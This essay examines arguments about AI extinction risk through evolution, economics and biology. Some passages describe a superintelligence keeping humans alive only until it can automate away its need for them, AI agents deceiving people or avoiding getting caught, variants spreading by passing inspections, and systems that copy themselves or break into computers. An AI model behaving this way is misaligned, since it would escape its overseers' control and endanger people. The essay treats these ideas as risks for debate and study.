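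A partnership can also decline quickly. In *Concurrent ecological and evolutionary processes contribute to mutualism breakdown*, Bedwell, Lakis and colleagues (2026) studied plots in Michigan that had received nitrogen fertiliser for 33 years. They added soil from either these plots or neighbouring unfertilised ones to pots of clover seedlings that received no other nitrogen. Clover's preferred bacteria were about a third as common in the fertilised soil, and clover given that soil grew less well. A type of gene associated with poor partners was more than 28 times as common in its nodules. Bedwell and colleagues attribute about half of the reduced growth to good partners becoming rarer and about half to partners becoming worse.

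Partners that need each other to survive may still become independent under stress. *Mutualism breakdown underpins evolutionary rescue in an obligate cross-feeding bacterial consortium* describes bacteria that depended on each other for amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. When researchers exposed them to stresses that threatened both partners, the mutual dependence broke down. The paper suggests that where dependence prevents both partners from adapting, becoming self-sufficient may be the best way to survive.

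Unlike bacteria, a superintelligence could plan to become independent. If it knew that it would stop running without human workers, and that those workers might switch it off, it would have a reason to keep them alive for the time being and also a reason to replace them. Similarly, a factory owner who depends on one unreliable supplier keeps paying that supplier while looking for another. So a machine's understanding that it depends on people, which Richards and colleagues expect to protect them, could also lead it to seek the full automation they say would be dangerous.

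*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that the protection could extend beyond that point, because a superintelligence might spare people in case they turn out to be useful in ways it can't yet foresee. Some versions of this would "likely resemble domestication". The idea is reasonable up to a point. People freeze the seeds of wild wheat for much the same reason, in case plant breeders need their genes. But people can store seeds without protecting the world's wheat fields, and a superintelligence could similarly keep a few people without sparing the rest.

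### Work that pays less than it costs to live

Economics has its own version of the mutualism argument. In 1817 David Ricardo showed that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, a result known as comparative advantage. Suppose that in a day a machine can produce ten designs or make ten deliveries, while a person can produce one design or make five deliveries. If the machine makes five deliveries, it produces five fewer designs. Its owner therefore gains by trading fewer than five designs for the person's five deliveries, and the person gains by receiving more than one. Some people conclude that humans will always have work, however good machines become.

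The conclusion may be true, but people who still have work might not earn enough to live on. Suppose people do a job for 20 units of money and need 18 to live. A machine that does the same job costs 30, so employers hire people. If the machine's cost then falls to 15, nobody will pay a person more than 15. Someone who accepts 15 is better off than with no pay, so trade continues as Ricardo's theory predicts, but that person earns 3 less than they need to live.

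The result depends on more than the machine's running costs, as a few variations show.

| Situation | Cost of using a machine | A person's income | Cost of living | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines are expensive | 30 | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Machines become cheap | 15 | 15 | 18 | −3 |
| Machines are cheap to run but scarce | 25 | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Cheap machines also make food cheaper | 15 | 15 | 12 | 3 |
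| The government taxes machine work at 6 | 21 | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Everyone receives a payment of 5 | 15 | 20 | 18 | 2 |

The scarcity of machines is the best reason for optimism about wages. If an owner can rent out a machine for 25 to do medical research, an employer can't get it for 15 to do an ordinary job, so people keep that job at 20. This works only while machines are scarce, and high rents encourage companies to build more of them, which brings the rent down. Cheaper food would also help, though machines that need land and electricity could make both more expensive.

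Horses have already been through something similar. Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 but fewer than two million by 1924, according to the economic historian Gregory Clark's 2007 book *A Farewell to Alms*. Engines had taken over much of their work. Clark observes that every horse could still have kept a job at some wage, but that wage wouldn't have paid for its feed. Nobody set out to get rid of horses, and they didn't become extinct, but people bred fewer of them.

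Unlike horses, people can own machines and pass laws. Suppose an employer pays 15 units to rent a machine, of which 5 cover electricity and repairs and 10 go to its owner. If a person needs 18 to live, someone who owns one machine has to earn only another 8, and someone who owns two doesn't need a job. A tax on machine work or a payment to everyone could also close the gap between what people can earn and what they need. A minimum wage of 18 would not, because employers would still rent the machine for 15.

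Agüera y Arcas takes this danger seriously. He retells a thought experiment by the futurist Martin Ford, in which hard-working aliens land on Earth and offer their labor for free. Businesses hire them and make huge profits. Then most people lose their jobs and stop spending, and the economy collapses because the aliens don't buy anything. Ford's remedy is a basic income for everyone. As a partial precedent, Agüera y Arcas cites Saudi Arabia, which has used its oil wealth to pay citizens an allowance since 2017. The scheme excludes the country's many foreign residents, which shows how much depends on who makes the rules.

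Ricardo's theory compares trading with not trading, and leaves out theft. An AI system that could take the land on which people grow food would not need to buy anything from them. Comparative advantage therefore offers little protection against a rogue AI powerful enough to ignore property law. If AI systems do obey the law, governments and voters will decide what happens to people who can't earn a living.

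### How far behind are the robots?

All of this depends on how soon machines could do the physical work. In 2023, Richards and colleagues wrote that robotics was not developing at anything close to AI's pace, and was unlikely to, because software can be copied almost instantly and hardware can't. But in a 2025 book, Agüera y Arcas, one of those colleagues, writes that AI systems will "soon" have robot bodies and take on an enormous range of physical work.

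Robots have become more common. The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024, more than twice as many as ten years earlier, and about 4.7 million in use. Most of these stay in one place and repeat a few movements. Self-driving cars deal with much less predictable surroundings, and in February 2026 the American company Waymo said its cars were giving more than 400,000 rides a week. The cars still need people's help with some simple tasks. In Atlanta, Waymo has paid delivery workers to shut doors that passengers left open.

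Companies' plans suggest general-purpose robots are years away from running a factory. In January 2026 Hyundai, which owns the robot maker Boston Dynamics, announced that its humanoid robot Atlas would start work at a car plant in Georgia in 2028. Atlas will begin by sorting parts into the right order for the assembly line, and Hyundai hopes it will be assembling components by 2030.

Making chips without people would be harder still. The most advanced ones require lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, each with more than 100,000 parts from suppliers in many countries. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of those chips, employs more than 80,000 people even though its factories are already among the most automated in the world. Someone also has to mine copper, repair roads and replace transformers.

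So the essay's premise has held up fairly well for the supply chain as a whole, and less well for particular jobs such as driving. But it may overstate how much of the world economy a rogue AI would have to automate before it could do without most people. The AI would need only the parts that keep it running, and it could pay or trick people into doing the work it hadn't automated. Richards and colleagues consider whether an AI might manipulate people into building power stations for it. They propose teaching people to recognise manipulation, as companies now train staff to spot fraudulent emails. That training would be less useful against an AI that paid people fairly for legitimate work.

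### Time and warning

A sceptic can accept that AI systems will one day stop depending on people and still argue that this dependence protects us now. If an AI system killed everyone this year, the power grid would fail within days or weeks and the system would fail with it. That is a good reason to doubt stories in which a program wipes out humanity soon after becoming superintelligent, provided the program needs to keep running afterwards. To outlast people, a system would first need robots, mines and chip factories that could work without them. Building those in secret would be very hard, and the work would take years, during which people could study AI systems, make them safer or decide to stop developing them.

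This warning is the best use of the mutualism argument, and it holds even if mutualism doesn't last, but somebody has to act on it. In Ford's story, a business that refuses to employ the aliens goes bankrupt, and a country that bans them falls behind countries that don't. Companies and governments would face the same pressure to adopt robots. Automation also happens through thousands of separate purchases, each of which saves someone money, so there wouldn't be a few obvious moments to decide whether to go further. A mine that replaces its last drivers, for example, looks much like one that replaced half of them the year before.

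Agüera y Arcas expects "social and institutional friction" to slow the change, which seems likely. But years of good behaviour by AI systems would not show that people could safely become unnecessary to them, because a system that needs people has a reason to treat them well whatever it would do otherwise. Useful warnings during those years would come mostly from watching what robots and factories can do without human help.

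## Evolution in the arguments for AI risk

Two arguments for AI risk depend on biology. The first is that training will give AI systems goals their makers never intended, on the grounds that natural selection, an early example of training, gave humans goals other than spreading their genes. The second is that natural selection will act on AI systems themselves. Any serious mistakes about evolution in the case for AI risk are probably in these two arguments.

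### Selection as a kind of training

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, make the first argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Natural selection favored the genes that left the most copies, yet very few people try to leave as many copies of their genes as possible. They want things like sweet food and sex, which used to lead to surviving children and now often don't. People invented contraception to have sex without having children, and they sweeten drinks with sucralose, which tastes like sugar but supplies almost no energy.

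A neural network contains a very large number of adjustable values called weights. The usual training method, gradient descent, repeatedly calculates which small change to each weight would improve the network's score, and makes that change. It resembles natural selection in that both keep whatever does well, regardless of what the resulting mind wants. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that a powerful AI would probably want things that were only correlated with a high score during training, and that nobody could predict what those things would be.

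If they are right, a company could write down exactly the objective it meant and still get a system that pursues a different one. That would support the second step of the four-step argument and make the problem much harder to fix by choosing objectives more carefully.

Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, thinks this comparison reveals "roughly nothing" about how hard it is to give AI good goals. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), he divides any learner into three levels.

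| Level | In humans | In AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for how to learn | Genome | Training code |
| What the learner has stored | Connections between brain cells | Weights |
| What it is doing at the moment | Activity of brain cells | Activity in the network |

Natural selection acts on the genome. Much as in Byrnes's account of the brain, the genome supplies inborn rewards, such as the pleasure of sweetness, and each generation learns most of its values afresh. Gradient descent, by contrast, acts on the weights, where an AI system stores whatever values it has learned.

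Pope applies this to one of Yudkowsky's favourite examples, ice cream, which combines more sugar, fat and salt than anything our ancestors could find. No single mind trained in the ancestral environment and then misbehaved in the modern one, though the example can look that way. Prehistoric people learned to like honey and cooked gazelle, and modern people, starting from scratch with the same inborn rewards, learned to like ice cream by eating it. Pope concludes that AI developers shouldn't reward a system for bad actions. He doesn't claim this is easy, because developers often use reward functions that a computer has learned and nobody fully understands.

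He also points out that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection couldn't have made them want it. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about human values, which gives it a concept of them that gradient descent can use.

Pope is right that looser versions of the argument get the biology wrong by treating selection as if it wrote people's desires directly into their brains. But learning within a lifetime, which he considers a better comparison, shows a similar gap between what people want and the rewards that shaped their desires. A hungry person wants soup and rarely thinks about the reward circuit it activates. Pope says that training "almost never" produces a system whose goal is to maximise its training objective. In his view, language models predict text without wanting to, just as water runs downhill. So he agrees with Yudkowsky that a system's goals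 can differ from its training objective, but disagrees about how different and how dangerous they are likely to be. He puts the chance of doom at around 5 per cent.

Yudkowsky imagines all possible minds as a sphere, with every human in one tiny part of it. Pope replies that the minds people could build soon would also fill only a small part, because few learning methods work well and most of the training data is human writing. He cites an experiment that trained a network with almost 30 million weights to classify images by adjusting only 40 values. This suggests that networks that work well vary in far fewer ways than their size implies. It doesn't show that all those variations are harmless, and a model can learn from human writing to resist shutdown as well as to be kind.

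### Evidence from AI training

Researchers no longer need to rely on evolution to show that a system can learn the wrong goal. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so going right earned the same score as going for the coin. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it and kept going right.

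This experiment avoids Pope's objection, because it tested the same network before and after the change without any new training. It also offers some support for his optimism, because the agent ignored the coin much less often when the researchers moved it in just 2 per cent of the training levels. Developers can correct some wrong goals by training on more varied situations, if they know which situations they have left out. But they would find it difficult to include a real opportunity to take control from humans, because they can only simulate one, and a capable system might recognise the simulation.

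### Was fitness ever a goal?

Another objection is that natural selection never had a goal for humans to depart from. An AI system's training score comes from a rule that somebody chose, whereas fitness measures how well a variant spreads, and what increases it depends on the circumstances. In 1977, a drought on the Galápagos island of Daphne Major killed most of the ground finches with small beaks, because the remaining seeds were too hard for them to crack. After heavy rain in 1983, small seeds became plentiful and smaller beaks became an advantage, so it makes little sense to call either beak size the goal of selection.

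On this view, selection gave people fairly stable desires and was never directed at making them maximise their number of descendants. An anthropologist visiting 100,000 years ago would have seen people caring for their children, sympathising with each other and taking revenge, and could have correctly predicted that their descendants would do the same.

That is a fair correction to the claim that evolution "failed" to give humans the right goal, but Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires only that a process which keeps whatever scores well can produce a mind that cares about something other than scoring well. The anthropologist would also have had trouble predicting sucralose or the contraceptive pill, even if she understood why people liked sugar and sex. In more than half of the world's countries, women now have too few children on average to keep the population steady without immigration.

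The stability of human desires gives optimists some support, because it suggests that if training could give an AI decent values, those values might survive a great change in its circumstances. But humans are the only example of a species that became able to remake its environment so thoroughly. One example is enough to show that a species' desires can differ from what evolution selected for, but not to estimate how often AI training will produce a similar gap, or how often the result would be fatal to humanity.

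### Natural selection among AI systems

The second argument uses evolution as more than an analogy. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin listed three conditions for evolution by natural selection, which *The Selfish Machine* sets out:

1. Individuals in a population differ in their bodies or behaviour.
2. Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Those differences are heritable, so the offspring of successful individuals also tend to be successful.

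The conditions don't require DNA or living things. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that competition between developers will lead AI systems to meet all three. Companies, armies and individual users will want agents for different purposes, which provides variation. Each new system will reuse code, data or designs from earlier ones, and developers will imitate successful rivals, so later systems will resemble the ones that did well. Some systems will spread faster because they are, or appear to be, more useful.

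Hendrycks gives web browsers as an example of evolution outside biology. Internet Explorer lost users as browsers such as Chrome improved, and Microsoft replaced it with Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Chrome.

Hendrycks then argues that competition will favour selfish agents. Suppose one company orders its agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options, so it will sometimes make more money, and other companies may copy it. Companies that stop checking every decision their agents make will also save time and money. He expects the most influential agents to end up deceiving people, gaining power and protecting themselves, even if some developers build safe ones.

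Hendrycks says such agents can spread without intending to, as the lancet liver fluke does. This parasite makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat it. Flukes that do this reach their next host more often.

### How a small advantage spreads

Suppose companies have deployed 1,000 AI agents, and 10 of them belong to a new variant. The number of copies of the variant grows by 30 per cent a month, while the number of other agents grows by 10 per cent.

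| Month | Copies of the variant | Other agents | Variant's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| 12 | 233 | 3,107 | 7% |
| 24 | 5,428 | 9,751 | 36% |
| 28 | 15,503 | 14,277 | 52% |
| 36 | 126,462 | 30,604 | 81% |

The ratio of the variant to the other agents starts at 1 to 99 and is multiplied by 1.3/1.1 every month. It reaches 1 to 1 after ln 99 / ln(1.3/1.1) months, or about 27.5, so the variant has more than half of all deployments by month 28. This happens even if nobody withdraws the older agents, and by then there are more than 14 times as many of them as at the start.

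Hendrycks bases his claim that evolution can happen outside biology partly on the Price equation, which describes how the average value of a trait changes:

w̄ · Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w · Δz)

In this equation, z is an individual's value for the trait, w is the number of copies it contributes to the next generation, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance, Cov(w, z), measures how strongly having more of the trait is associated with leaving more copies. The last term measures changes in the trait between parents and offspring.

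In the example, z is 1 for the variant and 0 for every other agent. If the copies are exact, the last term is 0. In the first month the covariance is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.2, or 0.00198. Dividing by the average growth factor of 1.102 gives an increase of about 0.0018, so the variant's share rises from 1 per cent to 1.18 per cent. Once the variant has half of all deployments, the same calculation gives an increase of more than four percentage points a month. People who don't worry about a variant until it is common may therefore have little time to react.

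Developers can reduce the covariance by withdrawing copies of the variant. In this example, withdrawing just over 15 per cent of them each month would cancel the variant's advantage. Developers can also change the equation's last term by retraining each new version to remove the trait.

But the arithmetic is the same for any trait. The variant might be spreading because it deceives customers, or because it is cheaper and more polite. Hendrycks is right that evolution doesn't require biology, but he still has to show that selection will favor selfishness.

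### Are developers breeding AI?

Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine* that Hendrycks hasn't shown this. They accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding meets them too and has produced many meek and obedient animals. Dogs that attack people often die before they can breed. They think the important question is who controls reproduction. Most house cats choose their own mates, so biologists often regard cats as only partly domesticated. By the same standard, AI was fully domesticated when they wrote, because people decided which systems to develop and release. GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild.

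They accuse Hendrycks of using two meanings of natural selection. They say he shows that AI development fits a broad definition that includes breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses what will reproduce. Hendrycks had noted that the difference between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance in biology. That is true for whether a population evolves, but the difference can greatly affect what it evolves into, as wolves and spaniels show.

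Hendrycks also uses "selfish" very broadly to describe behaviour that spreads an AI system's information at the expense of humans. An AI that takes someone's job will often qualify, whatever its goals. By this standard, a washing machine that put a laundry worker out of a job would be selfish too. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he wrote with two colleagues, also counts as selfish systems that help people build more intelligent AI that is harder to understand. Evidence that such systems spread doesn't show that they would resist being switched off.

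Boudry and Friederich add that populations can be more or less Darwinian, an idea they take from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. In a typical Darwinian population, parents pass small, undirected variations to their offspring. AI developers make large changes on purpose and borrow ideas from competitors, so the history of AI looks less like a family tree. These differences make AI development less like the evolution of lions, but they could also make it faster.

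They don't claim that domesticated AI is safe. Some dogs are dangerous because people bred them to fight, and an army could develop AI to kill. But domestication can also produce aggression that nobody intended. In the 1990s the animal scientist William Muir selected hens for breeding by how many eggs their whole cage produced. Far fewer of these hens died from pecking than hens of a commercial strain selected for individual egg-laying. The commercial breeders controlled reproduction completely, but their selection method had favoured birds that did well by harming their neighbours.

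Hendrycks's agent that avoids getting caught could spread in much the same way. A company could choose a dishonest agent without wanting one, because it earned the most and nobody noticed why. The domestication reply therefore answers the claim that evolution as such makes AI selfish, but not the narrower worry about what companies reward. Muir's experiment also suggests a remedy, since he got gentler hens by changing what he measured.

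### What would make selection blind?

Selection would become blind if AI systems copied themselves without anyone deciding which ones to keep, and if the copies passed on differences that affected which ones survived. Over many generations, systems good at finding computing power and avoiding deletion would become more common, whether or not anyone wanted them. In the Human Progress essay on HAL, Boudry says it would be reckless to build "Robotic Park", an idea from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos in which millions of robots fight for control of a fenced-off factory and the winners reproduce.

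Boudry and Friederich point out that most computer viruses copy themselves without mutating, so they don't evolve by themselves. A language model that copied its weights exactly wouldn't either. To evolve, it would need some source of inherited variation, such as changing its own code or training its copies on new data.

Researchers have already created blind selection on a small scale. In Tierra, a digital environment, programs compete for memory and processing time, and parasites and deception have evolved without anyone designing them. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* contrasts this with the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a language model rewrites coding agents and the more successful ones produce further versions. The agents improve their own ability to program, but Boudry considers this a form of breeding because people chose the coding tests that measure their success.

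*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models an arrangement between the two. Humans decide which programs receive computing power, so they control fitness at first, while the programs design their descendants. It is as if a breeder chose among puppies that the parent dogs had designed. The breeder might still get gentle dogs, but only if she could tell them from dogs that just seemed gentle.

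Boudry and Friederich consider the possibility that an AI that understood how people were selecting it might hide its selfishness to pass their tests. They reply that this assumes the AI is already selfish, so it can't explain how selection would make it so. That is a good objection to Hendrycks's argument on its own. But an AI might first acquire a reason to deceive people from its task, or from imitating human writing, and selection could then preserve the deception because testers failed to detect it.

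### Evolutionary biologists on AI

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry use the term "evolvable AI" for systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. According to The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, their 2026 paper separates "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. This is close to Boudry and Friederich's distinction between domesticated and feral AI. But Müller and colleagues are more worried, and they give several reasons to think domestication protects less than it seems to.

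Breeders usually select animals and plants for traits such as fur colour or milk yield, which don't affect how easy they are to control. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, the trait that allows humans to control other species. Boudry responds that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves in a game, so it is weak evidence about an agent that can write software and use the internet.

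Müller and his colleagues also point out that anyone can copy and modify a model whose developer has published its weights. Boudry compares this to the medieval breeding of crops and dogs, in which thousands of people made choices independently. He thinks such varied preferences make AI in general less likely to become selfish. That seems reasonable for AI as a whole, but a single malicious or careless person could still release a self-replicating system.

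Once such systems were loose, attempts to remove them could make matters worse, in the same way that antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose that in the earlier example inspectors remove 20 per cent of the variant's copies every month. Its growth falls from 30 per cent to 4 per cent, so its share shrinks. But if one in a hundred of those copies can pass the inspection and also passes on this ability, the resistant strain starts with 0.01 per cent of all deployments and has half of them after about 55 months. The inspections delay the spread by a little over two years, and what eventually spreads is a strain they can't detect. (The calculation assumes that the inspectors never improve their methods.)

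Boudry agrees that feral AI would probably be very hard to eradicate, but he doesn't expect it to destroy humanity. Security experts have fought computer viruses for decades without either side winning permanently, and docile AI systems could help hunt the feral ones. He also notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. However, a parasite with several host species can wipe out one and survive on the others. The chytrid fungus, which infects amphibians' skin, appears to have wiped out dozens of species in the past half-century, partly because it can also live on species that tolerate it. A feral AI's hosts would be computers, so the comparison is reassuring for people only while the computers depend on them.

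Boudry published a shorter version of his criticisms in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that people can judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. Suppose a model has a 1 in 3,300 chance of failing badly each time someone uses it. Testers could run it 10,000 times and still have about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failures. If people then used it a million times a day, it would fail about 300 of those times.

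In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that testing behaviour carries some risk, but says dog breeders did the same for millennia without understanding genetics. He is right about the breeders, but a misjudged dog could not be copied, whereas a misjudged AI model could be running as millions of identical copies the next day.

They also disagree about deception. Boudry thinks language models only appear to deceive, because a model in use gains nothing by fooling anyone, whereas a moth's genes leave more copies when its disguise works. This is less convincing for a model still in training. If it persuades a human rater to approve a wrong answer, training makes similar answers more likely, so deception can become more common without benefiting the model.

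Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. They acknowledge that this behavior isn't yet a result of evolution, but think it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. Boudry supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents, though he doubts that current methods are bringing uncontrolled evolution close.

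Applying their field to AI has made some evolutionary biologists more worried. Szathmáry warned in a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research that evolving AI could "replace or at least dominate humans". Agüera y Arcas had used Szathmáry's theory of major transitions to predict a partnership between humans and AI. TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* reports the study's warning that self-replicating AI would eventually divert resources that people need to survive. According to *Robot Evolution*, evolving physical robots could do serious harm even if they were only as intelligent as animals, especially if they cooperated as ants do.

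Other biologists have been more measured. Rob Brooks, who studies evolution, says in the version of *The evolution of AI* (Open Forum, 2026) published by Stuff that keeping a breeder's control over AI would make catastrophe less likely but wouldn't rule out escape. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey considered a different possibility, that people and AI could become parts of a new kind of individual on which selection acts as a whole.

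An older essay, *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book*, uses biology to reach a more reassuring conclusion. Its writer recalls that the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy tried to persuade him that computers would evolve to succeed humans. He replies that this can't happen unless computers learn to replicate without human help and keep getting better at it. He is right about evolution, but a machine that never reproduced could still cause a catastrophe while pursuing a goal.

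These publications contradict the idea that anyone who understands evolution will dismiss AI risk. They don't show what most biologists think, since worried biologists have more reason to write about it. The most detailed argument against alarm comes from Boudry, a philosopher.

Both sides would also have to decide when a system has become dangerous enough to need controls. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators can't use the distinction between breeding and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose testing the whole system in which an AI agent operates, because a model that can't evolve alone might evolve once it has tools to copy and modify itself.

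## What intelligence can do in biology without experiments

In some stories about how AI could kill everyone, an AI invents a new technology for doing so by thought alone. Sceptics object that cells are too complicated to predict from first principles, so biologists learn what they do through experiments, which are slow and often give unclear results. They think people trained in computing overrate pure thought because they can usually test an idea in their own field within seconds.

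### Yudkowsky's nanotechnology

In one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, a superintelligent AI designs microscopic machines that copy themselves, spread around the world and kill everyone at the same moment. He called the machines "diamondoid bacteria". He offered the scenario as a lower bound on what such an AI could do, reasoning that an AI much smarter than him would find a method at least as good.

A computational physicist who writes as titotal looked for the science behind the phrase "diamondoid bacteria", which Yudkowsky seems to have coined in 2021 (titotal, 2023, *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*). The closest real research was an early-2000s project to build "nanofactories" out of diamond-like materials. These would assemble objects molecule by molecule, including more nanofactories, and the researchers hoped to have them on sale by 2030.

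Nearly everyone on the project was a theorist, and only one experimental team joined, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. His team spent ten months on diamond and got only a few poor images of its surface. Without good images they couldn't tell whether they had put an atom in the right place, so they switched to silicon, which is easier to work with. Nobody could use the theorists' detailed calculations about the best tool for placing carbon atoms on diamond. titotal describes this as the kind of practical problem that theorists easily miss.

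Moriarty told titotal that we are "a long, long, loooong way" from Yudkowsky's scenario. titotal guessed that nanofactories are at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they are possible at all. In 1999, Yudkowsky had guessed that the technology would arrive by 2010. Another critical essay, *grey goo is unlikely*, points out that tiny machines would face some of the same limits as living things. A shortage of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria, and a machine made of something rare would similarly struggle to find material for its copies.

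These are good reasons to doubt the diamond version. But bacteria are tiny machines that copy themselves, so physics doesn't rule out such machines in general. titotal is more than 95 per cent confident that something self-replicating and more impressive than bacteria and viruses is possible. So the disagreement is mostly about how fast an AI could develop it.

### Who would do the experiments?

In the comments on titotal's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, agreed that ordinary human science probably wouldn't produce nanofactories in our lifetimes. But he asked whether a million superintelligences could do it within a few years, and guessed there was about a 50 per cent chance they would build some kind of very powerful nanofactory.

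titotal thought they would probably fail, because experiments would hold them up. A program can play a hundred thousand games of Go in a minute, but in a laboratory someone has to order parts, prepare samples and work out what went wrong last time. An AI that relies on human staff therefore has to work at their pace. It could build an automated laboratory instead, but that would also need people and would probably take more than a few years.

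Kokotajlo replied that people would only do the AI's manual work, so it needn't go at a normal human pace. He thought a specialised automated laboratory might take less than a year, or perhaps a couple of years, if the superintelligences had an obedient nation working for them. titotal doubted that everyone in such a nation would keep quiet about the plan. Kokotajlo hadn't assumed secrecy, but agreed that it would make the work harder. He also said, probably correctly, that he had more or less made up his 50 per cent and that titotal's numbers were no better founded.

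Kokotajlo also said that if nanotechnology took ten years or longer, the superintelligences would probably have better ways of taking over. This point matters more to the case for extinction, because the third step of the four-step argument requires only that an AI gain some means to act, which could include existing weapons or people willing to work for money. titotal's essay examines one proposed method and doesn't claim to refute the risk as a whole.

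Still, the case for AI risk would be somewhat weaker without this scenario. Yudkowsky's lower bound holds only if the machines are feasible. Without them, or something equally sudden, an AI would need a slower plan that gives people more time to notice. titotal thinks people would have a very good chance of detecting and stopping an attempt to build nanofactories if they looked for one.

### Protein folding

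Risk proponents can point to the prediction of protein shapes, where computation replaced a great deal of laboratory work. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape by experiment can take months or years. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many shapes from the amino acid sequence alone, often about as accurately as an experiment. The structural biologist Venki Ramakrishnan, then president of the Royal Society, said this had happened decades before many people in the field would have predicted.

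So experts in biology can underestimate what computation can do, though programmers can also overestimate it. AlphaFold could predict a protein's shape without a new experiment because it had been trained on about 170,000 structures that experimenters had worked out over half a century. No comparable data exist on self-replicating nanomachines, because nobody has built one.

Designing a new protein is a harder test, because nature hasn't already shown that the design works. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had designed binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target. The models worked with little human help after the first instructions. According to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, more than 20 per cent of the designs worked, with success rates for individual targets ranging from zero to 90 per cent. At least one design worked for 14 of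 the 15 targets. Anthropic reported these success rates itself, but two outside laboratories did the testing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*.

A success rate of 20 per cent is very useful to someone with a laboratory, but much less useful to someone who can't run tests. If each design has a 20 per cent chance of working, independently of the others, ten designs give an 89 per cent chance of at least one success. But suppose a machine needs 20 new parts, each with the same independent chance of working. The chance that all 20 work the first time is 0.2²⁰, or about one in 100 trillion. Someone who could test each part separately would need about five attempts per part on average, or 100 tests in all.

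Better predictions reduce the need for testing, but they have to be extremely accurate. If each part had a 90 per cent chance of working, the whole machine would still fail about seven times in eight. At 99 per cent, it would work about four times in five. The real odds would be worse, since parts that work separately may not work together. A superintelligence might reach 99 per cent, but AlphaFold's history suggests that it would first need a large amount of experimental data about similar parts.

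### Marginal returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, who trained in biophysics before he worked on AI, has tried to describe more exactly how far intelligence can speed up science. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagines millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He rejects both the view that they would transform the world within days and the view that they would add very little.

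An air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots doesn't help much once it has run out of planes. Amodei applies this idea from economics to intelligence. He suggests asking how much being smarter helps with a particular task, which he calls the "marginal returns to intelligence", and what limits progress on the task once intelligence is plentiful.

He lists five such limits. The first is the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow at their own pace. The second is a lack of data. Particle physicists, for example, have many clever theories but too few measurements to choose between them. The third is that some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a superintelligence could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can. The fourth is that laws and human habits slow things down, as the rules for clinical trials do. The fifth is the laws of physics,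 which nobody can get round.

To illustrate the first limit, suppose a ten-year research project consists of six years of thinking and planning and four years of experiments. There are eight experiments, each takes six months, and they have to be done one after another.

| Situation | Thinking | Experiments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 6 years | 4 years | 10 years |
| Thinking is 100 times faster | 0.06 years | 4 years | 4.06 years |
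| The project also needs half as many experiments | 0.06 years | 2 years | 2.06 years |
| Each experiment also takes half as long | 0.06 years | 1 year | 1.06 years |

Faster thinking alone cannot bring the total below four years. To finish sooner, an AI would have to choose its experiments more cleverly or invent quicker ones. Amodei expects AI to do both over time, and suggests that it might find ways to learn from cells in a dish what researchers now learn from live animals.

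He predicts that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, but he is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one. His estimate relies on many projects running at once, so it doesn't require each one to go ten times faster. A rogue AI that needed one particular invention would gain less from this parallel work, unless it could pursue several plans and use whichever worked first.

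Amodei's main reason for optimism is that a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive much of the progress in biology. He thinks cleverer researchers could have made many of them sooner. His example is CRISPR, a natural defence system in bacteria that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. Biologists had known about it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it this way. The example is less clear than he suggests, because biologists spent some of that time finding out what CRISPR does. They didn't show by experiment that it protects bacteria from viruses until 2007.

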